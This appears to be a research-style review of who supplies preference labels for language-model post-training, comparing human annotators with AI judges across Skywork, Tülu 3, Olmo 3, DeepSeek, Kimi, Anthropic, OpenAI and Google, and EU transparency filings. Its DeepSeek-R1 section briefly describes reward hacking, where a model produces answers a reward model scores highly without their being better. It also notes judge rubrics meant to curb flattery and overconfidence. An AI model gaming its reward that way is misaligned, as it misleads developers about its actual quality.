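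Unusually, the human labels served mainly to test the reward model and to provide examples for the LLM judges, while the judges' labels made up most of the training data.

The second stage involved no people. Skywork ran the best reward model from the first stage on the remaining tens of millions of pairs and accepted any label that the model rated more likely right than wrong. Where the model disagreed with the label, LLM judges decided, again with gold pairs as examples. Skywork also trained a separate reward model on only the gold labels. Another filter passed a pair if its label agreed with this gold model and with either the LLM judges or the best first-stage model. About 5 million pairs passed this filter without new labelling. The whole process left 26 million pairs for training.

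#### How many pairs people checked

Skywork reports that "fewer than 500K pairs" went through full human verification, but its other figures suggest a much lower number. It says a team of fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the researchers, produced about 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for roughly nine months, which comes to 78,000 to 117,000 annotations over 39 weeks.

| Pairs checked by people | Share of the 26 million used | Share of all 40 million |
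|---|---|---|
| 500,000 (the reported upper limit) | 1.9% | 1.25% |
| 117,000 (3,000 a week) | 0.45% | 0.29% |
| 78,000 (2,000 a week) | 0.30% | 0.20% |

The lower totals of 78,000 to 117,000 annotations are consistent with "fewer than 500K", but they reduce the human share to a quarter or less of what 500,000 would imply. To reach 500,000 in nine months, the team would have needed nearly 13,000 annotations a week. The weekly figures seem more informative because they describe the work the team did, while "fewer than 500K" is only an upper limit. At Skywork's estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, the lower totals would cost between $8,000 and $82,000. Some of the researchers worked on the annotations unpaid.

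Most of these checks were probably quick, since each took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. For questions with objective answers, a language model had often marked each answer as correct or incorrect before the annotator saw it. The annotator still read the answers and made the decision, but in these cases that decision was closer to approving the model's marks than to judging the answers independently. How much people defer to the model in such cases is a separate question.

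#### What the checking added

Skywork tested how much its annotators contributed during the first round. It started with a reward model trained on the 80,000-pair set and added new pairs filtered in different ways. Adding pairs filtered only by LLM judges raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while adding pairs filtered by people raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model.

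The gain from human annotation depended heavily on what the annotators could see and use. In a second experiment, the starting model scored 71.0. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised this by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had the models' descriptions of each pair, and 3.2 when they had search engines and language models as well. The evidence therefore favours people working with tools over either LLM judges or unaided people, but it comes from one round of one project, and the early judges were far behind current models. Skywork acknowledges that cost kept it from using the latest reasoning models at scale, so the comparison may understate what automatic checking can now do.

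Skywork also concludes that human effort "drives most performance gains" although it covers only a couple of percent of the data. The results don't fully support this, because Skywork did not measure how much of the final gain depends on the human labels. In an experiment with an earlier collection of 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model. Adding pairs that the pipeline had filtered raised the score steadily, and the largest rise came in the second stage, where no people took part. The human labels may well have made this automatic filtering possible, since they trained the gold model and supplied the judges' examples. But Skywork did not run the whole second stage without them, because repeating the full process would have taken too long.

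A developer can use an existing reward model to train an assistant without collecting new labels. When the Skywork team did this with a small Llama model, its average score on four chat benchmarks rose from 33.2 after SFT to 40.9, slightly above the 40.2 of Meta's own assistant version. A report on such an assistant could truthfully describe its preference training as fully automatic, even though the reward model was built using human labels.

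In the second stage, people only spot-checked the results. They judged random samples of the pairs that the two reward models had kept and of those whose labels the models had reversed, and agreed with the decision on 86% of the kept pairs and 92% of the reversed ones. If the 86% held for all 26 million training pairs, people would dispute about 3.6 million labels, at least seven times as many as people had checked. Not all of those would be machine errors, since Apple's human graders disagreed with one another even more often.

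## Which developers report that a model supplies the judgments?

The Allen Institute for AI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, describe preference training in which people chose few or none of the preferred answers. The Allen Institute first used OpenAI's GPT-4o as a judge, then found a way to make preference pairs without one. DeepSeek and Moonshot had their models judge their own answers. Some of the newest models also have a final training stage with no preference labels, in which they learn from the probabilities that another model gives to each word.

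### GPT-4o as the judge

The Allen Institute's method for Tülu 3 adapts the one used to build UltraFeedback, which Lambert calls the first prominent synthetic preference dataset. For each prompt, four models picked at random from a pool wrote one answer each. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o then rated each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the chosen one, and a random answer with a lower average became the rejected one.

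If the four averages are 4.5, 4.25, 3.5 and 2, the answer with 4.5 is the chosen one and any of the other three may be the rejected one. The rejected answer can therefore be nearly as good as the chosen one or much worse, and DPO does not take the size of that gap into account.

Lambert and colleagues used 271,409 preference pairs for the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter version. They describe no step in which a person chose between two answers, so none of the preference labels are documented as human. People did supply many of the prompts. At least a third of those in the larger set came from WildChat, a collection of users' conversations with chatbots. People also chose the four qualities that GPT-4o rated.

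GPT-4o is a closed model, so outsiders cannot count the human labels that shaped its ratings. The Allen Institute could have used a judge whose training was better documented, with almost no loss in quality. In a test on 10,000 prompts, a model trained on GPT-4o's labels averaged 57.3 across the benchmarks, and one trained on labels from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had trained on its own annotators' comparisons, averaged 57.2. The weakest of the five judges tested, Llama 3.1 70B, led to an average of 56.6. The Allen Institute chose GPT-4o because it was easy to use, cheap and fast.

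One of its experiments shows that a "chosen" answer can still break the prompt's instructions. The team added explicit constraints to a group of prompts, had GPT-4o pick the best of four answers to each, and then ran code to check whether the chosen answers met the constraints. Only about 26,000 of more than 66,000 did. The other 60% or so may well have been the best of the four, but they broke an instruction. Adding only the verified pairs raised the score on IFEval, a test of precise instruction following, by one point and slightly lowered the overall average. The final training data kept the unverified version.

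Lambert and colleagues also rebuilt HelpSteer2, the human-rated dataset behind NVIDIA's 2024 reward model. They kept its prompts but used their own method to replace both the answers and the labels. Training on the rebuilt set gave better results. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o labels better than people do, because the answers also came from a different group of models.

### Pairs that need no judge

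In about 20,000 of the smaller model's pairs (7%), the way the pair was made determined which answer was worse, and GPT-4o rated neither answer. GPT-4o rewrote each prompt to relax one of its constraints, and an answer to the rewritten prompt became the rejected answer to the original.

The Allen Institute took this idea much further in its next family of models. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that preference training for the reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, used 200,000 prompts. For every prompt, the chosen answer came from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about one-fiftieth the size. No person or model compared the two answers. The Allen Institute had a practical reason to drop the judge, since the Tülu 3 method needs a varied pool of models to write answers, and few open models at the time showed their reasoning.

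The surprising part is that these pairs helped even though the chosen answers were poor examples to imitate. The Allen Institute tested this on a development version of its 7-billion-parameter model:

| Model | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen answers | 83.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected answers | 35.1 |
| Olmo 3 before preference training | 70.3 |
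| The same model after imitating the chosen answers (SFT) | 64.5 |
| The same model after DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |

SFT on Qwen3 32B's answers lowered Olmo's score by 5.8 points, although Qwen3 32B scored far higher than Olmo. The Allen Institute guesses that Olmo had already learned from better examples. DPO with the same answers as the chosen responses raised the score by 2.6 points.

The usual explanation, known as the delta learning hypothesis, is that DPO learns from the differences between two answers and learns little from what they share, such as the topic. If the larger model checks its arithmetic more often than the smaller one, checking appears more often in the chosen answers, and training makes the assistant more likely to do it. The assistant can therefore improve even if it already reasons better than the model that wrote the chosen answers.

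The Allen Institute replaced labels with the assumption that the larger model's answer is better, at least on average. In effect, it judged once that Qwen3 32B is a better model than Qwen3 0.6B and applied that judgment 200,000 times. The judgment was safe, given the models' benchmark averages of 83.2 and 35.1, but it can still be wrong about any particular pair.

How often labeling by model size is wrong depends on the two models and the task. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) compared these labels with known correct answers. The comparison could check only the 17.6% to 23.6% of pairs with exactly one correct answer. In most of the others, both answers were wrong, and the answer key could not show which was better. Among the pairs that could be checked, the size rule picked the correct answer 84.5% to 89.1% of the time on tasks that required searching for information, but about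 66% of the time on reasoning tasks. These models were much closer in size than the two Qwen3 models used for Olmo 3, so the rule was probably more accurate for Olmo 3.

Training seems to tolerate such errors. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) paired answers from two small Qwen models, with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and compared labels that always preferred the larger model's answer with labels from GPT-4o, made by the Tülu 3 method. Training on either set of labels gave comparable results, except on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality. In *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), which tested reasoning, pairs that ranked a 7-billion-parameter model's answers above a 3-billion-parameter model's worked about as well as pairs of correct and incorrect answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1.

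Other experiments had less success. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, pairs from 7-billion- and 3-billion-parameter search models in the same family failed to improve a stronger model, despite the difference in size. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (October 2026) tried many combinations of two answer-writing models. Averaged over the combinations, the effect on benchmark scores ranged from a loss of 0.14 points to a gain of 0.82. In one comparison, mixing answers from several combinations increased the gain from 0.55 points to 0.79. A developer who relies on the size rule still has to test which two models to use.

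Choosing the preferred answer by which model wrote it can also teach an assistant unintended habits. Larger models tend to write longer answers, so the assistant can learn to be wordy. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the version without visible reasoning, the Allen Institute limited the difference in length between paired answers to 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) in ordinary chat and multi-turn conversations. For the reversed pairs in *Nemotron-Cascade*, NVIDIA took the good answers from the original DeepSeek-V3 and the deliberately bad ones from its stronger March 2025 update.

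SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face, was an earlier example. *Olmo 3* cites it as a precedent for pairing answers from models of different reasoning ability, and as an exception to most recent open reasoning models, which had skipped preference training. SmolLM3 used SFT and DPO but no reinforcement learning.

#### Why Olmo 3 still used a judge

Olmo 3 Instruct's preference training used 259,922 prompts. Some of the pairs came from the two Qwen3 models and others from a judge, GPT-4.1, but the Allen Institute does not say how many came from each. The team first tried to modernise the Tülu 3 method by replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-4.1 and updating the pool of models that write the answers. The resulting pairs were no better than the data from its previous model, OLMo 2, and sometimes worse.

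The team suspected that the new models were all so good that the chosen and rejected answers differed little. It therefore included an answer from a weaker model in every group and always rejected the worst answer instead of a random one. In the example with averages of 4.5, 4.25, 3.5 and 2, the answer with 2 would now always be rejected. The Allen Institute calls these changes critical to the quality of the pairs, and the choice of answers to judge apparently mattered more than the upgrade to the judge.

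Olmo 3 Think's reinforcement learning also used scores from a model. Automatic tests handled maths, code and precise instructions, but about a fifth of the 105,000 prompts were general chat. Qwen3 32B scored each chat answer from 0 to 1, sometimes by comparing it with a reference answer. The same model had written the chosen answers in the previous stage, so any human preferences that shaped Qwen3 could have reached Olmo 3 through both stages.

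People at the Allen Institute still made some preference judgments, but about whole models instead of single answers. They tried candidate versions with a set of questions, which they call "vibe tests", and chose which version to keep based on their impressions and benchmark scores. For Olmo 3 Instruct, they took two candidates into reinforcement learning, one with the best scores and one that scored slightly lower but did better in the vibe test. These choices directly affected the released model, but a count of preference labels would not include them.

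### Models that judge their own answers

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, gave itself feedback on open-ended questions, with several votes combined into one judgment. DeepSeek supported this choice with results from RewardBench, where DeepSeek-V3 was right 87.0% of the time, against 86.7% for the best version of GPT-4o tested. Taking the majority of six votes raised its accuracy to 89.6%. With these results, DeepSeek had little reason to pay OpenAI for labels, though they don't show how the model compares with trained human annotators.

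#### DeepSeek-R1's two reward models

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 labeled the 66,000 preference pairs used to train its helpfulness reward model. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order each time. DeepSeek averaged the four scores and kept a pair only if the difference between the answers exceeded 1. It also kept the chosen and rejected answers similar in length across the dataset, so that the reward model would not learn to prefer long answers.

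DeepSeek does not report that any person chose between answers, so people appear to have made none of these 66,000 labels. DeepSeek-V3 made at least 264,000 judgments to produce them, plus more for the pairs that DeepSeek discarded. People supplied prompts, some of which came from users who had agreed to share their data and others from public datasets.

DeepSeek trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with model-written answers, each labelled "safe" or "unsafe" according to written guidelines, but it does not say who or what applied the labels. These are not preference labels, since each judges one answer alone. The two sets together contain 172,000 examples. A model is known to have labelled 38% of them, but the true share could be anywhere from 38% to 100%.

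DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's last stage of reinforcement learning, because more steps could lead to reward hacking, in which the model being trained produces answers that the reward model scores highly but that are no better. For tasks with no reliable reward, DeepSeek had people create examples for supervised training instead of preference labels, and kept reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

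That last stage raised R1's score on Arena Hard from 75.6 to 92.3, while maths and coding improved only a little. The size of this gain is hard to interpret because a version of GPT-4 grades the Arena Hard answers, and DeepSeek had used the benchmark's prompt format when it asked DeepSeek-V3 for labels. R1 may have become more helpful to people, but it was also trained to produce answers preferred by a model judge with much the same instructions as the Arena Hard grader.

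#### Kimi K2's written criteria

Moonshot AI published some of the criteria that its model used to judge its own answers. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), K2 wrote several answers to a prompt, then acted as critic and ranked them by comparing them in pairs. The critic used three kinds of rubric: core rubrics, which stated the general values that Moonshot wanted in an assistant; prescriptive rubrics, which banned particular tricks that might win a higher score; and rubrics that Moonshot's data team wrote for specific kinds of request.

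Under the core rubrics, answers should be clear, relevant and conversational, with an objective tone and no flattery. If a user expects a choice, the answer should offer a single, well-defined one. The two published prescriptive rules forbid opening with praise for the user or the question, and forbid explaining why the answer is good. Both presumably target habits that had earned high scores from the judge without helping the user. Moonshot could make some rubrics mandatory, but K2 was otherwise free to weigh them against its own preferences.

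Suppose a user asks which of two laptops to buy for university. One answer praises the question, then lists both laptops' merits without choosing. Another recommends the lighter one and gives a reason. The first breaks a prescriptive rule and fails the core rubric on clarity, so the critic should rank the second higher. The critic would probably prefer the second even if the right choice depended on something the user had not mentioned, such as the software the course requires.

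Moonshot acknowledges that the rubrics may favour answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous, and the critic often penalised disclaimers such as "I might be wrong". K2 could therefore overstate its certainty. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, and synthetic preference data the reverse. Human annotators would disagree about how much hedging they like, but a single critic with one set of rubrics biases every answer in the same direction.

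Before K2 began judging, Moonshot trained it as a critic during SFT on a mixture of open and in-house preference datasets. The report omits the size of these datasets and the number of labels that came from people. People made almost none of the judgments during K2's reinforcement learning, but they may have supplied many labels for its training as a critic.

Moonshot then kept updating the critic during reinforcement learning, using tasks whose answers could be checked automatically. The idea is that learning to recognise correct solutions in maths or code also makes the critic more reliable on questions of taste. This training might help it judge factual accuracy or depth of reasoning. It is less clear how it would help the critic judge how much empathy a message needs, and the report includes no separate test of this step.

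Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and left the training details to a separate technical report, so the launch post (Kimi, 2026) does not show whether K3 judged its own answers in the same way.

#### DeepSeek-V4 without a separate reward model

By 2026 DeepSeek had stopped using reward models of the kind it built for R1. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that conventional RLHF needs extensive human annotation for tasks that are hard to check automatically. DeepSeek instead prepared training data with rubrics and had the same network write and evaluate the answers, using reinforcement learning to train it in both roles.

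Training a judge this way requires some standard for good judgments. Human annotations presumably provide part of it, since DeepSeek says the method needs "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". This suggests a low but nonzero human share, though DeepSeek gives no number, and the annotations could be preference labels, scores or something else. DeepSeek also doesn't say whether people or models wrote the rubrics. That may matter more than the number of annotations, because the rubrics apply to every answer the model judges.

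Language models tend to rate their own answers above those of other models, but this bias cannot decide between two answers from the same model. When one network both writes and judges the answers, a more worrying problem is that the same error can affect both roles, so the network may write a false claim and then approve it. DeepSeek reports that the combined approach gives "highly robust scoring", but does not include a comparison with human judgments that would test this.

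### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

DeepSeek used self-judging to train specialist models for DeepSeek-V4. The released model came from a later stage, on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns to match the probabilities of one or more teachers. Neither humans nor models choose between two answers in this stage.

The student first writes an answer to a prompt. A language model produces text one token at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. The teacher reads the student's answer and calculates its own probabilities at each position. A simple version of the training signal for each token is:

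log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.4, the result is about +1.39, and training makes that token more likely. Swapping the two probabilities gives about −1.39, and training makes the token less likely. A preference label only identifies the better of two whole answers, while this method gives a 500-token answer 500 separate corrections.

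The student writes the answers because it has to learn to recover from its own mistakes. If it trains only on a teacher's answers, it seldom sees the half-finished, slightly wrong text that it will produce in use. One bad token can then leave it continuing text unlike its training data, which makes another mistake more likely.

DeepSeek weighted each specialist teacher by importance. It also compared the teachers' and student's probabilities for all of the more than 100,000 possible next tokens at each position, instead of only for the token the student wrote. This takes more computation but makes training more stable. Distillation replaced the final round of reinforcement learning that had combined the different skills in the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2.

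Lambert lists GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and MiMo-V2-Flash, from the phone maker Xiaomi, among the other leading models trained with new forms of distillation. Xiaomi, like DeepSeek, used several specialist teacher models. This approach appeals to large companies partly because separate teams can each build a specialist and then merge the results.

A distillation stage uses no preference labels of its own, so there is no human share to calculate. The student model acquires preferences only through its teachers, and the stage would look the same whether people or a model had labelled the teachers' preference data. We therefore can't tell who supplied the preferences behind GLM-5 or MiMo-V2-Flash just from the fact that they used distillation.

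A newer variant needs no separate teacher. Lambert describes how the coding company Cursor used it to train Composer 2.5, which is built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A model reviewed Composer's attempts at programming tasks against a list of common bugs and, when it found a bug, inserted a hint into the text. Cursor then trained Composer to produce the same probabilities without the hint as it had with it. The reviewing model judged where the code had gone wrong, but it gave that judgment as a written hint rather than a score or a preferred answer.

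## What do OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose about their own mix?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each partly described how people labelled preference data for their early models, but the mix of human and AI labels used for their newest models is unknown. The clearest figure is from a 2022 Anthropic experiment in which people made 42.5% of the comparisons. In 2026, Anthropic still mentions workers who select preferred answers, and OpenAI mentions vendors who create training data but doesn't say how much.

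### An audit of six model families

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) audits the public documents on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, from research papers to system cards, the reports that companies publish alongside a new model. Chalkidis asked the same ten questions about each model family. Three concern the goals of training: what they are, who chose them and which comes first when they conflict. The other seven concern the data: how annotators work, how the company hires and prepares them, where the prompts come from, whether the company filters the human preference data, how much of it there is, how training uses it and whether the company publishes it.

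Chalkidis graded the answers from 0 (no information) to 4 (information that meets the standards of open science). Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed high-quality information, and only about early projects. Their later documents mostly cover benchmark results and new capabilities.

The decline in disclosure is clearest for the volume of preference data. Chalkidis counts about 51,000 prompts with human preference data for InstructGPT and about 160,000 comparisons in a dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, while Llama 2 had 1.4 million. OpenAI mentioned "additional labeled comparison data" for GPT-4 but gave no number. The audit found no volumes for later Claude models or for any version of Gemini or Gemma.

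Even the InstructGPT figure is easy to misread. Chalkidis attributes about 10,000 of the prompts to hired labellers and 41,000 to OpenAI's customers, and finds it unclear how customers could have compared answers without guidelines. The customers probably only wrote prompts, since Ouyang and colleagues describe contractors ranking the answers. The total of about 51,000 exceeds the 33,000 prompts in InstructGPT's training set, probably because it includes prompts OpenAI held back for testing.

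The "human" labels in the early papers also came from people chosen in different ways. OpenAI screened its labellers partly by how well they agreed with its own researchers, so its labels favoured the researchers' judgments. Anthropic mostly recruited its most prolific workers and did not filter them by agreement, hoping to get more varied opinions.

The audit's finding that developers are disclosing less information applies only to these six families. Chalkidis left out DeepSeek, Kimi and the Allen Institute's Olmo models. DeepSeek published the exact number of preference pairs used to train R1's helpfulness reward model in 2025, and the Allen Institute did the same for Olmo 3's preference training.

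### Hidden workers or fewer workers?

Chalkidis argues that companies' silence about human feedback is "labor obfuscation", in which they rely on people's work while keeping it hidden. Journalists have reported since 2023 that AI companies outsource this work around the world, mainly to poorer countries. The audited documents do not mention labelling on this scale. Without knowing who the workers are, outsiders can't examine their pay and conditions or how their backgrounds affected the labels.

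The charge fits some companies better than others. Chalkidis quotes a passage from the Claude 3 documentation in which Anthropic says it uses data work platforms whose workers select preferred answers, and notes a similar statement for Claude 4. Anthropic acknowledges the labour there, but does not say how many workers it uses, where they live or what they earn. Chalkidis also contrasts the later silence with early openness about a "predominantly US-based" workforce. That describes Anthropic's annotators, but 53% of InstructGPT's labellers were in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States.

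A company that had stopped using many human labellers would also have little to report about them. Chalkidis suggests three reasons besides secrecy why reports now give less detail: companies care more about reasoning and agents, they may have nothing new to say about human feedback, and AI feedback and automatic tests have taken over much of the work. Only the third implies fewer human labels, so a missing number is poor evidence of whether a company uses many labellers or few.

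Lambert calls the collection of human preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process. As of 2026, no open model had been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Competition helps explain this, as do contracts that often forbid buyers to publish the data. But a company that can't release a dataset may still be able to say how big it is. Meta published the number of comparisons behind Llama 2 without releasing the comparisons themselves. Competition seems a better explanation for the missing counts, because a rival could use them to estimate a company's budget and priorities.

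Companies that sell human data are not a reliable substitute source. According to Lambert, some have named AI developers as customers for publicity without having worked with them. Even an accurate sales figure would overstate how many human labels went into a finished model, since developers probably spend millions of dollars on preference data they never use.

### Anthropic's 42.5%

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues tried to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. Anthropic's previous assistant often refused to discuss sensitive subjects because crowd workers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. The new method replaced those workers' judgments with a model's, in two stages.

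In the first stage, a helpful assistant answered a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply, such as a request for help with hacking a neighbour's wifi. It criticised its answer according to a written principle and rewrote it. Bai and colleagues repeated the criticism and rewriting several times per prompt, then trained a new model to imitate the rewritten answers and ordinary helpful ones.

In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a separate "feedback model" compared them using one of 16 principles, picked at random each time. One principle was to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The label recorded the probabilities the feedback model gave the two answers, scaled to add up to 100%, so 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B would become 75% and 25%. These graded labels worked much better than labels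 that recorded only the winner.

People still judged helpfulness. Bai and colleagues combined the two kinds of comparison to train one reward model:

| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Total | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 135,296 | 182,831 | 318,127 | |
| Labels made by people | 135,296 | 0 | 135,296 | 42.5% |
| Prompts written by people | 135,296 | 42,496 | 177,792 | 55.9% |

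There were about 1.35 AI labels for every human label. This ratio depends on how many prompts Anthropic chose to generate, because each harmful prompt produced one AI-labelled comparison, and a model wrote 140,335 of those prompts. If Anthropic had used only the harmful prompts that people wrote, the same amount of human labelling would have made up 76.1% of the labels.

Bai and colleagues used no human labels for harmlessness because they wanted to show that the method worked, not because the resulting ratio trained the best assistant. They note that they could have mixed human and AI labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Chalkidis treats the experiment as part of the documentation for the first Claude model because nothing closer exists, but that doesn't make 42.5% a figure for Claude.

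Human preferences also shaped the harmlessness half. The assistant that wrote and revised the first answers had learned from human helpfulness labels. In a version of the experiment where the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing, it was also an assistant trained on such labels. Bai and colleagues chose the 16 principles themselves, and admit they did so in a fairly ad hoc way.

Anthropic added 965,442 more model-written prompts for the final reinforcement learning. These needed no new labels, but they reduced the human-written share of all prompts to about 14%.

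Bai and colleagues argued that written principles make training more transparent than human labels do, because anyone can read a page of principles, but nobody can easily summarise what tens of thousands of labels taught a model, even if a company publishes them. This is a fair reason to publish a constitution, as Anthropic still does. But a constitution describes the behaviour Anthropic wants, so readers need separate information to know whether people or models judged the answers. Bai and colleagues also warned that automating this supervision could obscure how decisions are made.

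#### What the 2026 system cards disclose

Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 was still fairly specific. It listed "data-labeling services and paid contractors" as a source of training data and named both RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback among the post-training techniques.

By July, Anthropic had removed these details. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 refers instead to "public and private datasets" and to synthetic data from other models. The card describes the post-training as "rigorous" and aimed at the values in Claude's constitution, but its account of training doesn't mention human or AI feedback. The September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has almost the same wording.

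All three cards still include a short paragraph on crowd workers, who help improve Anthropic's models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". This is the most direct evidence that Anthropic still has people choose between answers, but it describes the company's models in general and gives no numbers.

Anthropic still used preference data to train Opus 5, although its wording has been vaguer since July. Its *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026), which EU law requires, is dated one day before the Opus 5 system card. It lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among both the text and the image training data. People probably supplied some of the preference data, but neither document says what share of the labels they made.

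The same summary mentions human judgments from outside the paid workforce. Anthropic may train on conversations that users have agreed to share or have rated with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and on data from its own employees' use of internal models. A thumbs-up rates only one answer, but it still records a person's preference, which a count of contractors' comparisons would leave out.

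### OpenAI after InstructGPT

InstructGPT remains the OpenAI model with the best-documented labellers. According to Chalkidis, OpenAI hired them through Upwork, a freelancing site, and the data company Scale AI. Three quarters were under 35, and 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree. OpenAI also published the final version of the labelling guidelines. OpenAI had labellers put helpfulness first when they made the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished model.

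OpenAI was already mixing human and AI-generated labels for GPT-4 in 2023. It collected more human comparisons to train the reward model and added synthetic ones to discourage GPT-4 from making up facts that were not in a text it had been given. OpenAI did not say how many of each it used. Chalkidis found even less detail in the GPT-5 documentation from August 2025, where OpenAI says that it "post-trained our models to reduce sycophancy" and trained them to follow its safety policies, but not whose judgments it used.

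OpenAI's published safety methods suggest that some of those judgments came from models. In deliberative alignment, which Chalkidis compares to AI feedback, a reasoning model learns from model-written answers and the reasoning behind them. As in Constitutional AI, the training data comes largely from models.

This could greatly reduce the need for human labels in safety training, where a company can write down much of what it wants. It implies little about the rest of post-training. In Anthropic's 2022 experiment, AI feedback replaced every human label for harmlessness and none for helpfulness. OpenAI's description of GPT-5's safety training is consistent with a similar division, or with having models judge both.

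OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra*, an EU filing from September 2026, gives more detail about who creates data than about who judges it. OpenAI says that it and its vendors create data to improve the model on a wide range of tasks, and that experienced professionals produced examples of real office work. These examples could be sample answers, preference labels, rubrics or complete tasks. The filing does not mention preference data.

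OpenAI names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the models that generated synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra. It also used specialised internal models and third-party models. If any of these judged answers, GPT-6 Astra could have inherited preferences from people who never worked for OpenAI. But the uses OpenAI lists, such as examples for instruction following, coding and safety, do not clearly include judging.

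According to the filing, OpenAI may also train on people's use of ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, subject to their privacy settings. OpenAI has sometimes shown ChatGPT users two answers and asked which they prefer. Lambert notes that developers may use such choices to train a model or only to evaluate it. If OpenAI trains on these choices, its human labels come from unpaid users as well as contractors.

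### Google's human raters

Google never published a count of InstructGPT-style comparisons that outsiders could use as a starting point. It reported that human raters for the first Gemini models gave "relative preferences over candidate responses" as well as feedback on single answers, and that it trained reward models on this data. For safety, it concentrated on prompts likely to produce harmful answers. The Gemini 1.5 documentation also mentions comparisons, but Chalkidis found no figure for the amount of data in either case and lists no documentation for Gemini 2.

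Google was equally brief about Gemma, its family of open-weight models. For the first version, it said it collected pairwise preferences from human raters and trained a reward model on them, using the same formula as InstructGPT. For Gemma 2, it described a new reward model that gave more weight to long conversations, but didn't say whether the labels were also new. Google did not disclose how many human judgments it used for either version.

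Google's statements show that people supplied preference labels for the early Gemini and Gemma models. They don't rule out that AI supplied some labels too, and they are weak evidence about models released two years later. For Gemini 3, released in November 2025, the advocacy group Open Future found only a very brief description of the training data in the model card. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* makes the same complaint about GPT-5's card and says that both cards gave far less detail than the EU's template requires.

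### What EU law asks for

The EU's AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of the content used to train any general-purpose AI model. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a standard form as a "common minimal baseline". According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the duty took effect on 2 August 2025 and became enforceable a year later, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market when the duty began. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July 2026, four days before enforcement started.

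The form asks about public datasets, private datasets, web crawling, user data, synthetic data and any other sources. It has no field for who or what made the preference labels. A company could mention human labels under private datasets or other sources, and AI labels under synthetic data, but it does not have to list them separately from other data in those categories. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that the law is meant to help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. For that purpose, the source of a book or photograph matters more than the source of a preference label.

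The form's size ranges are also far too coarse for preference data. For text, a company chooses one of three ranges, and both OpenAI and Anthropic chose the largest, "more than 10 trillion tokens". If each of Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 1.4 billion tokens, or 0.014% of 10 trillion. A company could therefore replace every human label with an AI label and still select the same range.

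The form asks companies to name any models on the market that generated their synthetic data. OpenAI named three, while Anthropic listed only types of model, such as "large language models".

Researchers at Trinity College Dublin grade the filings from A+ to F for transparency and usefulness. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* project had found 80 summaries by autumn 2026, and lists another 46 models that appear to need one but for which it found none. Google made 14 of those, Anthropic six and OpenAI four. The list is preliminary and includes image, video and robotics models, but Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol are also on it. Gemini 4 is not on any of the project's lists. Among the filings it has graded are these:

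| Filing | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| Google, Gemma 4 | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

The usual problem is vagueness. For example, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.6 Luna* evaluation says that OpenAI followed the form's structure but lost points mainly for answering generally where the form encourages detail.

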